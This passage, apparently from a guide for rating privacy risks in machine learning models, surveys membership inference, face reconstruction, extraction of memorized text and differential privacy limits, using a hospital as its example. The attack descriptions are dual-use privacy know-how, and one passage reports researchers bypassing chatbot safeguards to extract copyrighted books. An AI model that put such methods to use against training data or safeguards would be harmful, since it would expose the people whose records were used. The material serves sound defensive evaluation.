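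Removing duplicates can also make members and non-members differ. The MIMIR benchmark drops non-members that overlap too much with the training data but doesn't filter members the same way. According to Wang and colleagues, a word-count classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some MIMIR subsets.

A hospital could easily make the same mistake by comparing patients admitted in 2019, whose records it used for training, with patients admitted in 2025. New treatments and billing codes would separate the two groups even if the model leaked nothing. The remedy is to choose the non-members at random before training and then check that a classifier without access to the model can't tell the groups apart.

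### Evidence on large language models

With better-matched test sets, most of the early success disappeared. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. They give two main reasons. First, developers train these models on enormous collections and use most of the text only about once, so each document leaves little trace. Second, non-members share a lot of text with members. In the average Wikipedia article outside the training set, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training set.

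These attacks used little compute and no purpose-built reference models, so a stronger attack might still have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacking them with LiRA. Under typical training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. It reached 0.797 when they trained a model for ten passes over the same data.

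Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. Half of all the texts in the experiment were members, so a score in this range multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 2.4%. For many individual texts, changing the order of the training data could also reverse the classification. Hayes and colleagues couldn't practically extract any of the 713 texts from the model, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Confirming that a text was a member therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can recover it.

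In a 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues took models partway through training and used the data that came next in training as non-members, so members and non-members came from the same shuffled collection. None of the six attacks they tested beat chance by a statistically significant margin on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the standard errors were about 0.013, so they could have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

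*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-count classifier then separated the two groups no better than chance. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' 0.18 margin over chance.

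Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with new documents inserted into the training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length, source and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Their reference model was the developer's own model from the same stage, trained on the same data without the insertions. It was a nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

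For documents that the model had processed once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack found only 3.8% of members (95% interval 2.9% to 4.8%). At that rate, 79% of membership claims would be right if half of the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. Attacks without a reference model had an AUC of at most 0.566. These simpler attacks mostly measure how predictable a text is, so they would score above chance if the members happened to be easier to predict. This may explain part of the disagreement with Shi and colleagues, who did not match their groups on difficulty.

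The low average again conceals large differences:

- Repetition. For scientific papers, the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The last figures rest on about 100 pairs each.
- Type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.
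- Number of documents. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.990.

The last result agrees with *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), which argues that attacks on language models work only when the tester has several documents. For a rater, this means that a person with hundreds of emails in the training data is more exposed than a person with one, and that a test on single documents would miss the greater exposure.

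All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and their training data is public. The results are a reason to doubt sweeping claims about leaks from a chatbot's original training data. They are much weaker evidence about leaks from a model that a hospital has trained many times over on the same few thousand records, because the repetition helps the attacker.

### Whether an outsider can know the false positive rate

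Attackers, and writers who suspect a company of using their work, have a harder time measuring confidence in a membership claim than laboratory researchers do. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can establish the false positive rate of such a claim for a large commercial model. That would require training the same model many times without the document and counting how often the attack still identifies it as training data. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat it.

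Researchers usually estimate an attack's false positive rate by running it on documents that the model can't have trained on, such as newer ones. Apart from the problem with dates, this measures the rate across those documents rather than the rate for the document in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document that gets a low loss in half of all training runs by chance, even when it isn't in the data, while every other new document always gets a high loss. Tests on the other documents would suggest a false positive rate of zero, even though the true rate for this document is 50%.

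Another substitute is to compare a published article with the author's unpublished drafts. This fails because other people quote and discuss the published version, so a model may predict it well without having trained on it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, even scientific papers that they had not inserted became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar ones. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks on other models often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, so they can identify a small group of similar records but not reliably the one that was in the training set.

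Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence of membership. First, a publisher can insert a random number into each article before release, then check how well the model predicts it compared with other numbers the publisher could have drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the true number has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first among 1,000 candidates, so the false positive rate is known without any retraining. The second kind, a hidden statistical watermark in the text, works on a similar principle. The third is a long passage extracted from the model, which would be extremely unlikely to produce it by chance.

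The owner of a model can still rate a finding despite this argument. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates audits that an owner runs before release from claims that outsiders make about a model in use, and the objection mainly concerns the second. An owner has the list of training records and can count the false claims. When an outside researcher reports a leak, the owner can ask for the attack's predictions on a set of records and compare them with the list. This gives an average over many records, though, and the rate of false claims for one named patient could be higher, particularly if the training data includes a near-identical record. The attacker doesn't have the list, which weakens any single accusation but won't prevent a careless attacker from publishing one.

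### What a finding has to report

A rater can use a membership finding only if it includes enough information to recalculate the posterior probability of membership. The right-hand column gives an invented report for the hospital model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | 400 of 10,000 members, or 4.0% (95% interval 3.6% to 4.4%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 10,000 non-members, or 0.10% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.18%) |
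| Source of the non-members | Patients from the same years, held out at random before training |
| Prior | 1%, for an attacker who knows only that the person lives in the region |
| Access | Public interface with confidence scores, no weights |
| Queries and preparation | One query per record, 64 reference models trained on another hospital's data |
| Threshold | Set on the reference models and then left unchanged |
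| Most exposed records | The attack flags 60 of the 100 patients who ranked highest in earlier training runs |

The interval for the false positive rate deserves the most attention. In the example, the posterior is about 29%, but uncertainty in that rate alone means it could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. If an attack makes no false claims about 1,000 non-members, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Supporting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members with no false claims. A submission that tests 200 records can't show a low false positive rate, even if it makes no false claims.

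The number of queries affects how easily a defender could notice or limit an attack. Shokri and colleagues' method needs only one query per target if the attacker already has suitable data for the shadow models. Otherwise, the attacker first has to query the model repeatedly to construct artificial records. More queries don't necessarily make an attack stronger. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that sends 100 slightly altered copies of each record and found that it did no better at low false positive rates.

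An owner who can't train reference models can instead use a method from Dodd and colleagues, which estimates LiRA's true positive rate from the target model's losses on its own training and test data. For image models, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a model that exposes 30% of its members from one that exposes almost none, but not to tell 1% from 4%. Ruling out a better attack would require an upper bound on the leakage, which neither this estimate nor a direct test provides.

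The most exposed records need a separate test. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags at extremely low false positive rates varies widely between training runs, while a ranking of all records by vulnerability is more stable. The hospital should therefore use some training runs to identify the patients who look most exposed and other runs to measure how often the attack flags them, both when their records are in the training data and when they aren't. If it uses the same run for both, it will count patients who looked exposed by chance in that run as permanently exposed.

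## Judging a reconstruction, from resemblance to exact copy

A tester can count errors in membership claims because each claim is either true or false, but a reconstruction can be partly right. A recovered face may have the right jaw and the wrong eyes, and a recovered medical letter may combine the patient's real name with an invented diagnosis. Whoever rates such a result first has to decide how close it is to the original and whether the attacker could judge this too.

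Reconstructions range from a general resemblance to an exact copy. The table shows four points in that range, using invented examples from a hospital that trained one model on staff photographs and another on letters to patients.

| Point on the line | Staff photographs | Letters to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of a class | A blend of the faces of everyone on one ward | A plausible letter about a hip replacement |
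| Recognizable likeness | A face that colleagues would recognize as one nurse's, but that matches no photograph on file | A letter with one patient's age, ward and operation, in made-up wording |
| Near copy | One photograph from the file, slightly darker | One real letter with a few words changed |
| Exact copy | The same photograph, pixel for pixel | The same letter, word for word |

An attacker who reconstructs a typical member of a group learns only about the group. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) points out that an attack on a classifier of cats and dogs still shows what sort of data to expect if it produces cats and dogs but none of the training pictures. An attacker who reconstructs a likeness of a person learns about that person. Only a near or exact copy reproduces a record, and an inference attack that produces one can do the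 same damage as leaving the record in an open folder.

### A face recovered from a name

The best-known likeness comes from the 2015 paper by Fredrikson and colleagues. They trained face recognition models on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people and kept three more of each person for testing. The attacker has only the model and a person's name.

The attack starts from a blank image and measures the model's confidence that it shows the named person. It then calculates how a small change in each of about 10,300 pixels would affect that confidence, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. It stops when the confidence is high enough, when 100 steps have brought no improvement, or after 5,000 steps. The attack took 1.4 seconds on average with the simplest model and about 12 and 22 minutes with two more complex ones.

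To test whether people could recognize the recovered faces, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker compared a recovered image with five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The right person was among the five in 80% of the trials. For the simplest model, workers answered correctly in 75% of all trials and identified the person in up to 87% of the trials that included their photograph. Guessing among the six answers would be correct about 17% of the time. The two complex models produced blurrier faces and lower scores, but these were still at least double the score expected from guessing.

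The paper also reports a figure close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines these as workers who completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right, so the figure partly reflects how they were selected. The 75% figure for all workers is the better one to quote. Both figures come from a line-up of five faces, and a likeness good enough to pick one face out of five may be useless for finding a stranger in a city.

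The test also measured likeness rather than copying. The model had not trained on the photograph of the target in each line-up, so a worker could succeed only by recognizing the person. The attack optimizes for the model's confidence, not for a match with any one photograph, so it produces the kind of average that Shokri and colleagues described. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) likewise stresses that the recovered image is not an example from the training set.

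These times are for an attacker who has the weights. Someone who can only send queries must estimate each pixel's effect separately, which takes roughly 20,000 queries per step. At the paper's average step counts, this is about 115,000 queries for the simplest model and 64 million for the slowest. Fredrikson and colleagues put the time for the complex models at 50 to 80 days. When they rounded the simplest model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the query-only attack no longer produced a recognizable face. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

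### Detail supplied by an image generator

Directly adjusting pixels produces unrealistic pictures when the target is a modern high-resolution model. Most attackers therefore search only among images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker usually trains one on public photographs of other people, or downloads one already trained on them. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version of this attack called PPA. It generates many random faces and keeps those that the target model most confidently assigns to the chosen person. It then adjusts their lists of numbers to raise that confidence, and keeps the best results.

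The generator provides the attacker's prior knowledge of what faces look like. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the usual generator was trained on a public dataset that shares no people with the two standard test sets. Skin texture, hair and background will therefore look convincing however little the target model leaks. A rater who compares a sharp reconstruction with a real training photograph can easily mistake detail from the generator for detail leaked by the target model.

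According to the same source, a fixed generator is unlikely to produce the actual private images, because the public photographs differ from them as a group. A 2025 survey of data reconstruction attacks, also titled *SoK*, adds that these attacks work at the level of a class, so if a person has several photographs in the training set, a close match to any particular one is unlikely. Most results of this kind are therefore likenesses at best.

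High confidence from the target model doesn't show that a reconstructed face is right either. Zhang, Lan and colleagues studied three published defences and found that all of them make a model overconfident about strangers' faces. The attack's search then ends early, at a face that the model assigns to the target with near certainty but that looks little like the target. When the researchers softened a defended model's confidence scores without changing any of its predictions, the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 84%. The defence had steered the search to the wrong faces, but much of the information was still in the model.

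### Who decides whether the face matches

Asking people to judge reconstructions is slow, so researchers usually use a second classifier instead. They train it on the same private photographs as the target model and count a reconstruction as a success if the second classifier assigns it to the right person. Nearly all published success rates above 90% come from this method.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that using a second classifier to judge reconstructions inflates the results. An attack adjusts an image until one classifier accepts it, which is also how researchers make adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier. Such images often fool other classifiers trained on the same data for the same task, as the second classifier is. Ho and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, compare each reconstruction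 with four real photographs of the person and answer yes or no. The table gives some of their results for undefended models. FaceScrub and CelebA are collections of celebrity photographs.

| Attack and private data | Generator's training data | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on FaceScrub | Public photographs (FFHQ) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI on FaceScrub | Public photographs (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
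| IFGMI on FaceScrub | Faces from works of art (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI on CelebA | Photographs from CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI on CelebA | Public photographs (FFHQ) | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The artworks are the clearest warning against relying on the second classifier. It accepted nearly three-quarters of the images from a generator trained on paintings and sculpture, although almost none were likenesses. The two CelebA rows use the same attack and target model, but training the generator on more similar photographs raised the success rate by 25 points, as judged by Gemini. A report of a reconstruction should therefore name the data used to train the generator.

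The false positive rate here is the share of non-matching images that the second classifier accepts. Taking Gemini's answers as the truth, Ho and colleagues found rates from 41% to 99% across the undefended set-ups. As a control, they gave the classifier ordinary photographs of strangers, each labelled with a random FaceScrub name. It accepted 0.9% of these, compared with 89% of the attack's failed images. The classifier is good at telling people apart in ordinary photographs, so the errors come from using it on images that an attack has optimized.

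Gemini's answers can also be wrong, however. When Ho and colleagues used human judgement as the reference, the second classifier's false positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%. The human judgements therefore support the criticism but suggest a smaller error than the headline figures. Gemini's success rates also shifted by about three percentage points when the wording of the question changed. The first row suggests that the attack produced a likeness for a minority of its images, but the share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points.

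Scores can also be too low. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) point out in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers often test every defence with the same attack on fixed settings. In the paper's tests, changing only the attack's objective and step size raised its success against an undefended FaceScrub model from 82% to 97%, and against one of the strongest published defences from 11% to 69%. A failed attack therefore sets only a lower limit on what a better one could recover.

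Smith and colleagues then had a different classifier, trained to rely on more visible features, score the same images from the original attack. The undefended model's score fell from 82% to 46%, while the score for a model trained to resist adversarial examples rose from 43% to 90%. Changing only the classifier moved each score by more than 35 points, and the researchers treat neither classifier as correct.

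The higher success rates for adapted attacks also come from a second classifier, so the objection by Ho and colleagues applies to them too. Measuring the distance between reconstructed and real faces with another face recognition network helps distinguish real improvements from artefacts. For the undefended model, this distance fell as success rose, so the adapted attack probably produced better likenesses. For one of the models trained to resist adversarial examples, success rose from 68% to 84% but the distance didn't improve, so that gain may be largely an artefact.

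The two 2026 papers report different results for Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. Zhang, Lan and colleagues report that it cut PPA's success rate on FaceScrub from 86% to 11%. Smith and colleagues used the same type of network and the same data, but measured success rates of 49% with the standard attack and 91% with an adapted one. Their models must have differed, since even the standard attack gave different results. Still, a developer who relies on Mixup should have it tested with an attack tuned to it.

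Human judges remain the best check for faces. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) tested attacks on models that process both images and text, and people accepted 53% to 61% of the reconstructions across two sets of faces and one of dogs. For a single finding, the 2015 line-up is a good template because it includes wrong faces and lets judges reject every face. A hospital could run one with a few dozen people who have never seen the target, using decoys of similar age, sex and appearance.

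### Copies of particular training images

An attacker who has the weights can sometimes recover particular training images rather than a general likeness of a class. Under certain conditions, the trained weights satisfy equations that involve the training examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* introduced the attack, which searches for a set of images that satisfy the same equations.

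This has worked well on small networks with very little data. The examples in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) use training sets of 5 to 100 small images. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that models trained on fewer examples leak more of them, and in better quality. It also notes that the equations have no unique solution when the model has too few parameters for the number of images sought. A demonstration on 50 images is therefore poor evidence that the attack would work on a model trained on 10,000 scans.

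Whether an attacker can recognize a correct reconstruction depends partly on what they already know about the data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, if the training data doesn't span the whole space of possible inputs, infinitely many other training sets fit the model as well as the real one, and some are arbitrarily far from it. An attacker who doesn't know what the data looks like can't tell which set is real. A researcher who has the real images can tell immediately by comparing each output with the nearest one, and published pictures of successful reconstructions usually show that comparison.

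Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can reproduce training images too. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 1,280 different images from generators trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their method needed a known training set to search and several models trained on different parts of it, neither of which an outsider would have.

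The number of new images grows more slowly than the number of attempts. *MGE* (2026) describes an attack that produced about 131,000 candidates per test. Its success rate fell sharply as the number of candidates grew, and many of the hits were duplicates. Counting hits without removing duplicates will exaggerate how many people the leak affects.

*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) offers a workable rule for separating near copies from resemblances. It calls an image an exact copy if its content and layout are nearly the same as a training image's, allowing minor changes in light and colour. An image with the same general look but different objects or shapes is only a style copy. The researchers gathered about 200 style copies but only about 25 exact ones, because modern generators rarely produce exact copies.

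### Text and the number of attempts

Text is easier to judge because anyone with the original can check a copy word for word. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that a language model can reveal sensitive information from its training data when it completes a sentence. The standard test is now to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues with exactly the same text, usually for 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

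The standard test makes one attempt and has the model choose the most probable token at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss passages that an ordinary user would get. Chatbots normally choose among probable tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. One passage in the paper's experiments had a 16.2% chance of appearing on each attempt, but the standard test missed it because the correct token at one point was only the second most probable.

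They therefore measure the probability *q* that a single attempt produces the passage. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one copy in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Solving the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance of success *p* gives log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*), rounded up.

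| Chance per attempt (*q*) | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 299,572 |

A tester can calculate *q* in one pass, without making all these attempts, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the passage's tokens.

The standard test can greatly understate how much an attacker could extract with repeated attempts. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection on Pythia, a family of models trained on them. The standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited attempts would extract 9.04%. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But the standard test can also overstate the danger from an attacker who makes few attempts. On the smaller model, it took about 170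 attempts per email before 1.3% of the emails were nearly certain to be extracted.

With enough attempts, a model might produce the right text by luck, so the tester also needs passages that the model can't have memorized. Hayes and colleagues used emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

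Luck matters much more for short secrets. A random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so 6,932 random guesses give a 50% chance of finding it even if the model has memorized nothing. For a code, a card number or a date of birth, the tester should compare *q* with the chance of guessing the secret from its format alone.

### Whole books

The most extensive measurements of this kind are of books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. They calculated *q* for overlapping passages throughout each book, then measured how much of the book was in passages where *q* exceeded a given value. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. All three models in the table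 had trained on both books.

| Model | Book | *q* of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Estimating its memorization from a random sample of passages across the whole collection would have obscured this, because it would have given an overall figure of about 0.6%.

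An attacker who can extract most of a book in separate pieces may not be able to extract them in order. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately with *Harry Potter* and obtained a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from one short prompt.

Their controls make luck an implausible explanation. They count a passage as extracted if *q* is at least 0.1%. In new books published after Llama 3.1's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near that value. A model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books still reproduced lines from the King James Bible that one of the books quotes. Similarly, extracting the standard paragraph about wound care from a hospital's letters reveals nothing about any patient.

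Commercial chatbots are harder to measure because outsiders can't see the token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four chatbots from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued book text on request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Extraction didn't always succeed, but the results show that a refusal to repeat a text is no evidence that the text is absent from the model. A rater should therefore ask whether the tester tried to get past the refusal.

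### When to call a result a disclosure

None of these sources defines when a reconstruction becomes a direct disclosure. The four tests below are a synthesis of the evidence above, and a result should pass all of them before a team treats it like a leaked file.

**Are the fields that matter right?** Overall similarity is a poor guide, because a reconstructed letter can match 98% of the original's words and still have the wrong diagnosis. A reconstruction can also recover very little and still expose something sensitive. In another experiment from 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a public model trained on a survey about steak, in which 332 people had also said whether they had ever cheated on a partner. Using the model's internal details, the attack correctly identified about 12 of the 57 who had, with no false positives. It recovered only that one field for each person, but revealing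 it could end a marriage. The tester should list the sensitive fields in advance and report accuracy for each. As with any inference, the accuracy has to exceed what an attacker could achieve without the model.

**Can the attacker recognize a correct output?** An attacker can often check a phone or card number by other means, as Hayes and colleagues note, much as one could test a key obtained through Heartbleed. Getting the same long passage repeatedly, word for word, is fairly good evidence that the model memorized it. If only the hospital can confirm a diagnosis, the attacker can't tell whether it is correct.

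**How many wrong outputs accompany each correct one?** When *q* is 0.1%, there are about 999. This hardly matters if the attacker can test every output. An attacker who can't has a 0.1% chance of picking a correct one at random. Counting repeats may help the attacker choose, for instance if one diagnosis appears in 30 of 100 outputs and no other appears in more than five. But a common diagnosis such as diabetes may be the most frequent output for every patient, so the tester should run the same prompts with the names of people outside the training data.

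Hayes and colleagues suggest comparing the number of attempts an attack needs with the number an attacker could afford or the service allows. If a service permits 1,000 queries a day, 693 attempts fit into one day, while the 64 million queries for the slowest face model would take about 175 years. The limit only slows an attacker this much if it applies across accounts, and it has no effect once the weights are public.

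The table applies the tests to three results from this section and two invented ones.

| Result | Fields that matter | Recognizable as correct | Wrong candidates | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face from the simplest 2015 model | A likeness, but no actual photograph | Only with a picture of the person | Few | Seconds with the weights, about 115,000 queries without | Inference |
| Images from the weights of a small network | Close for some images | Only with knowledge of the data | Possibly unlimited | Weights needed | Inference, unless the attacker can check |
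| *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B | Nearly perfect | Yes | Few | One prompt | Disclosure |
| Card number with *q* = 0.1% | Exact | Yes, by trying a payment | About 999 per correct one | 693 attempts for an even chance | Disclosure |
| Diagnosis with *q* = 0.1% | Exact | No | About 999 per correct one | 693 attempts for an even chance | Inference |

The card number and the diagnosis have the same probability and cost, and both are exact when they appear. They differ only in whether the attacker can identify the correct output. Both would get the same rating under Microsoft's reconstruction row if the hospital's data is confidential.

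One output can also contain both kinds of result. Suppose a chatbot produces a letter with a patient's real name and address, which anyone can look up, and a diagnosis that is right in 60% of such letters. The name and address count as disclosed, and the diagnosis counts as an inference. The finding should list them separately, because a reader who confirms the address is likely to believe the diagnosis as well.

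## Limits on leakage when no attack has succeeded

Suppose the hospital runs every attack it has the resources to run against its model, and none beats the baseline. A better attack may still work against the same model next year, as LiRA did where the loss-threshold attack had found almost no members. A rater who had only the older attack would have recorded no leak, and a hospital that had published the weights on that basis couldn't have taken them back. Attacks give a lower limit on leakage. A rater also needs an upper limit, and the main way to get one is differential privacy.

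### What differential privacy allows an attacker

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, a method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The δ term allows rare failures. A method that published each patient's file with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε at 0, so δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients.

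Training also has to involve randomness. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* explains that if training were deterministic, an attacker who knew all the other records could train one model with the target's record and one without it, then check which matched the released model.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to claim that a certain patient is a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR) for that patient, and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR):

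TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the models that lead to no claim, with D and D′ swapped, gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

If δ is 0, including a record in the training data makes any given trained model at most e^ε times as likely. Seeing the model can therefore raise an attacker's odds that the record was included by at most a factor of e^ε. The table leaves out δ.

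| ε | Largest rise in the odds | Highest TPR at a 0.1% FPR | Highest posterior from a 1% prior | Highest posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.74% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 times | 5.5% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

Even an ideal attack gives only weak evidence of membership at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 the guarantee places almost no limit on what an attack could reveal about membership. Developers often choose values in this range. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes "ε below 10" as a common rule of thumb in deep learning.

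These limits hold for each patient individually, including the most unusual ones, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. They hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the training set. But they cover only what the patient's own record adds to the attacker's knowledge, so they wouldn't prevent most of the inference in the warfarin study.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of the standard training algorithm. At each step, it draws a random batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters. It clips (shortens) any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the changes, and adds random noise before updating the model. Clipping limits how much one record can affect the update, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The developer calculates ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps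 and the share of records in each batch.

### From membership to reconstruction

A guarantee that is useless against membership inference can still prevent reconstruction, because the attacker has much more to find out. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* proves that, when δ is 0:

Chance of a successful reconstruction ≤ e^ε × baseline

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that shows a four-digit licence plate. With 10,000 equally likely numbers, the baseline chance of guessing the plate is 0.01%. The chance of recovering it is at most 0.55% at ε = 4 and 30% at ε = 8. At ε = 10 the bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit.

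An attacker who tries to reconstruct a whole record from almost no prior knowledge has a far smaller baseline chance of success, so a much larger ε is enough to protect the record. In tests on handwritten digits, *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* found that even large values of ε stopped its attack with negligible loss of accuracy. Under strong privacy guarantees, the attack still produced realistic digits, but they did not match the target.

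For a severity rating, the baseline has to be the probability of guessing the sensitive part of the record. If an attacker knows everything about a patient except a diagnosis that one patient in ten has, the formula sets no limit at ε = 4, no matter how hard the full record would have been to guess.

Hayes and colleagues calculated a tighter limit from the details of DP-SGD instead of from ε alone. They gave the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The older limit was already trivial at ε = 10, while the new one was close to the success rate of their best attack. They then held ε at 4 and changed the batch size. When each batch contained 1% of the records, the limit was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. At 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. Two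 models with the same ε can therefore differ in how much they leak, so a rater should ask for the training settings as well as ε.

Kulynych and colleagues show that one limit applies to attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out. Singling out means finding a description that fits only the target's record, and is a first step towards re-identification. The chance that any of these attacks succeeds is at most the highest true positive rate that any membership attack could reach at a false positive rate equal to the baseline, which is the chance of success without the model. The table above therefore applies to these attacks too. At ε = 4, an attacker who could guess a secret 0.1% of the time without the model can guess it at most 5.5% of the time with it.

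The limit is lower still if the developer calculates the whole curve of possible error rates, because a single value of ε describes that curve only roughly. Kulynych and colleagues compare three methods on the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which have an ε of 10.6. Under the standard method, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. The limit falls to 73 points under an intermediate method and 52 under theirs.

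Developers can use the extra precision to add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences and capped an attacker's gain at 15 points. With their calculation, they needed about 20% less noise than with the older one, and the model's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

When a limit depends on the baseline, a developer can also make the risk look small by choosing a convenient baseline. For attacks that infer a patient's HIV status, Kulynych and colleagues distinguish a "marketer", who guesses from how common HIV is, from a "journalist", who looks up the patient's background first. They warn that setting the baseline too low makes a release look safer than it is. A high baseline can also mislead, because it leaves little room for improvement. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even an attacker who identified every patient correctly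 would be only 0.01 percentage points more accurate than one who always answered "no".

### Auditing a guarantee

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, but only for the algorithm it describes. A programming error can leave the real model less private than the proof implies. Auditors attack the model to obtain a lower limit on ε, and if this exceeds the claimed value, the claimed value is too low for that model.

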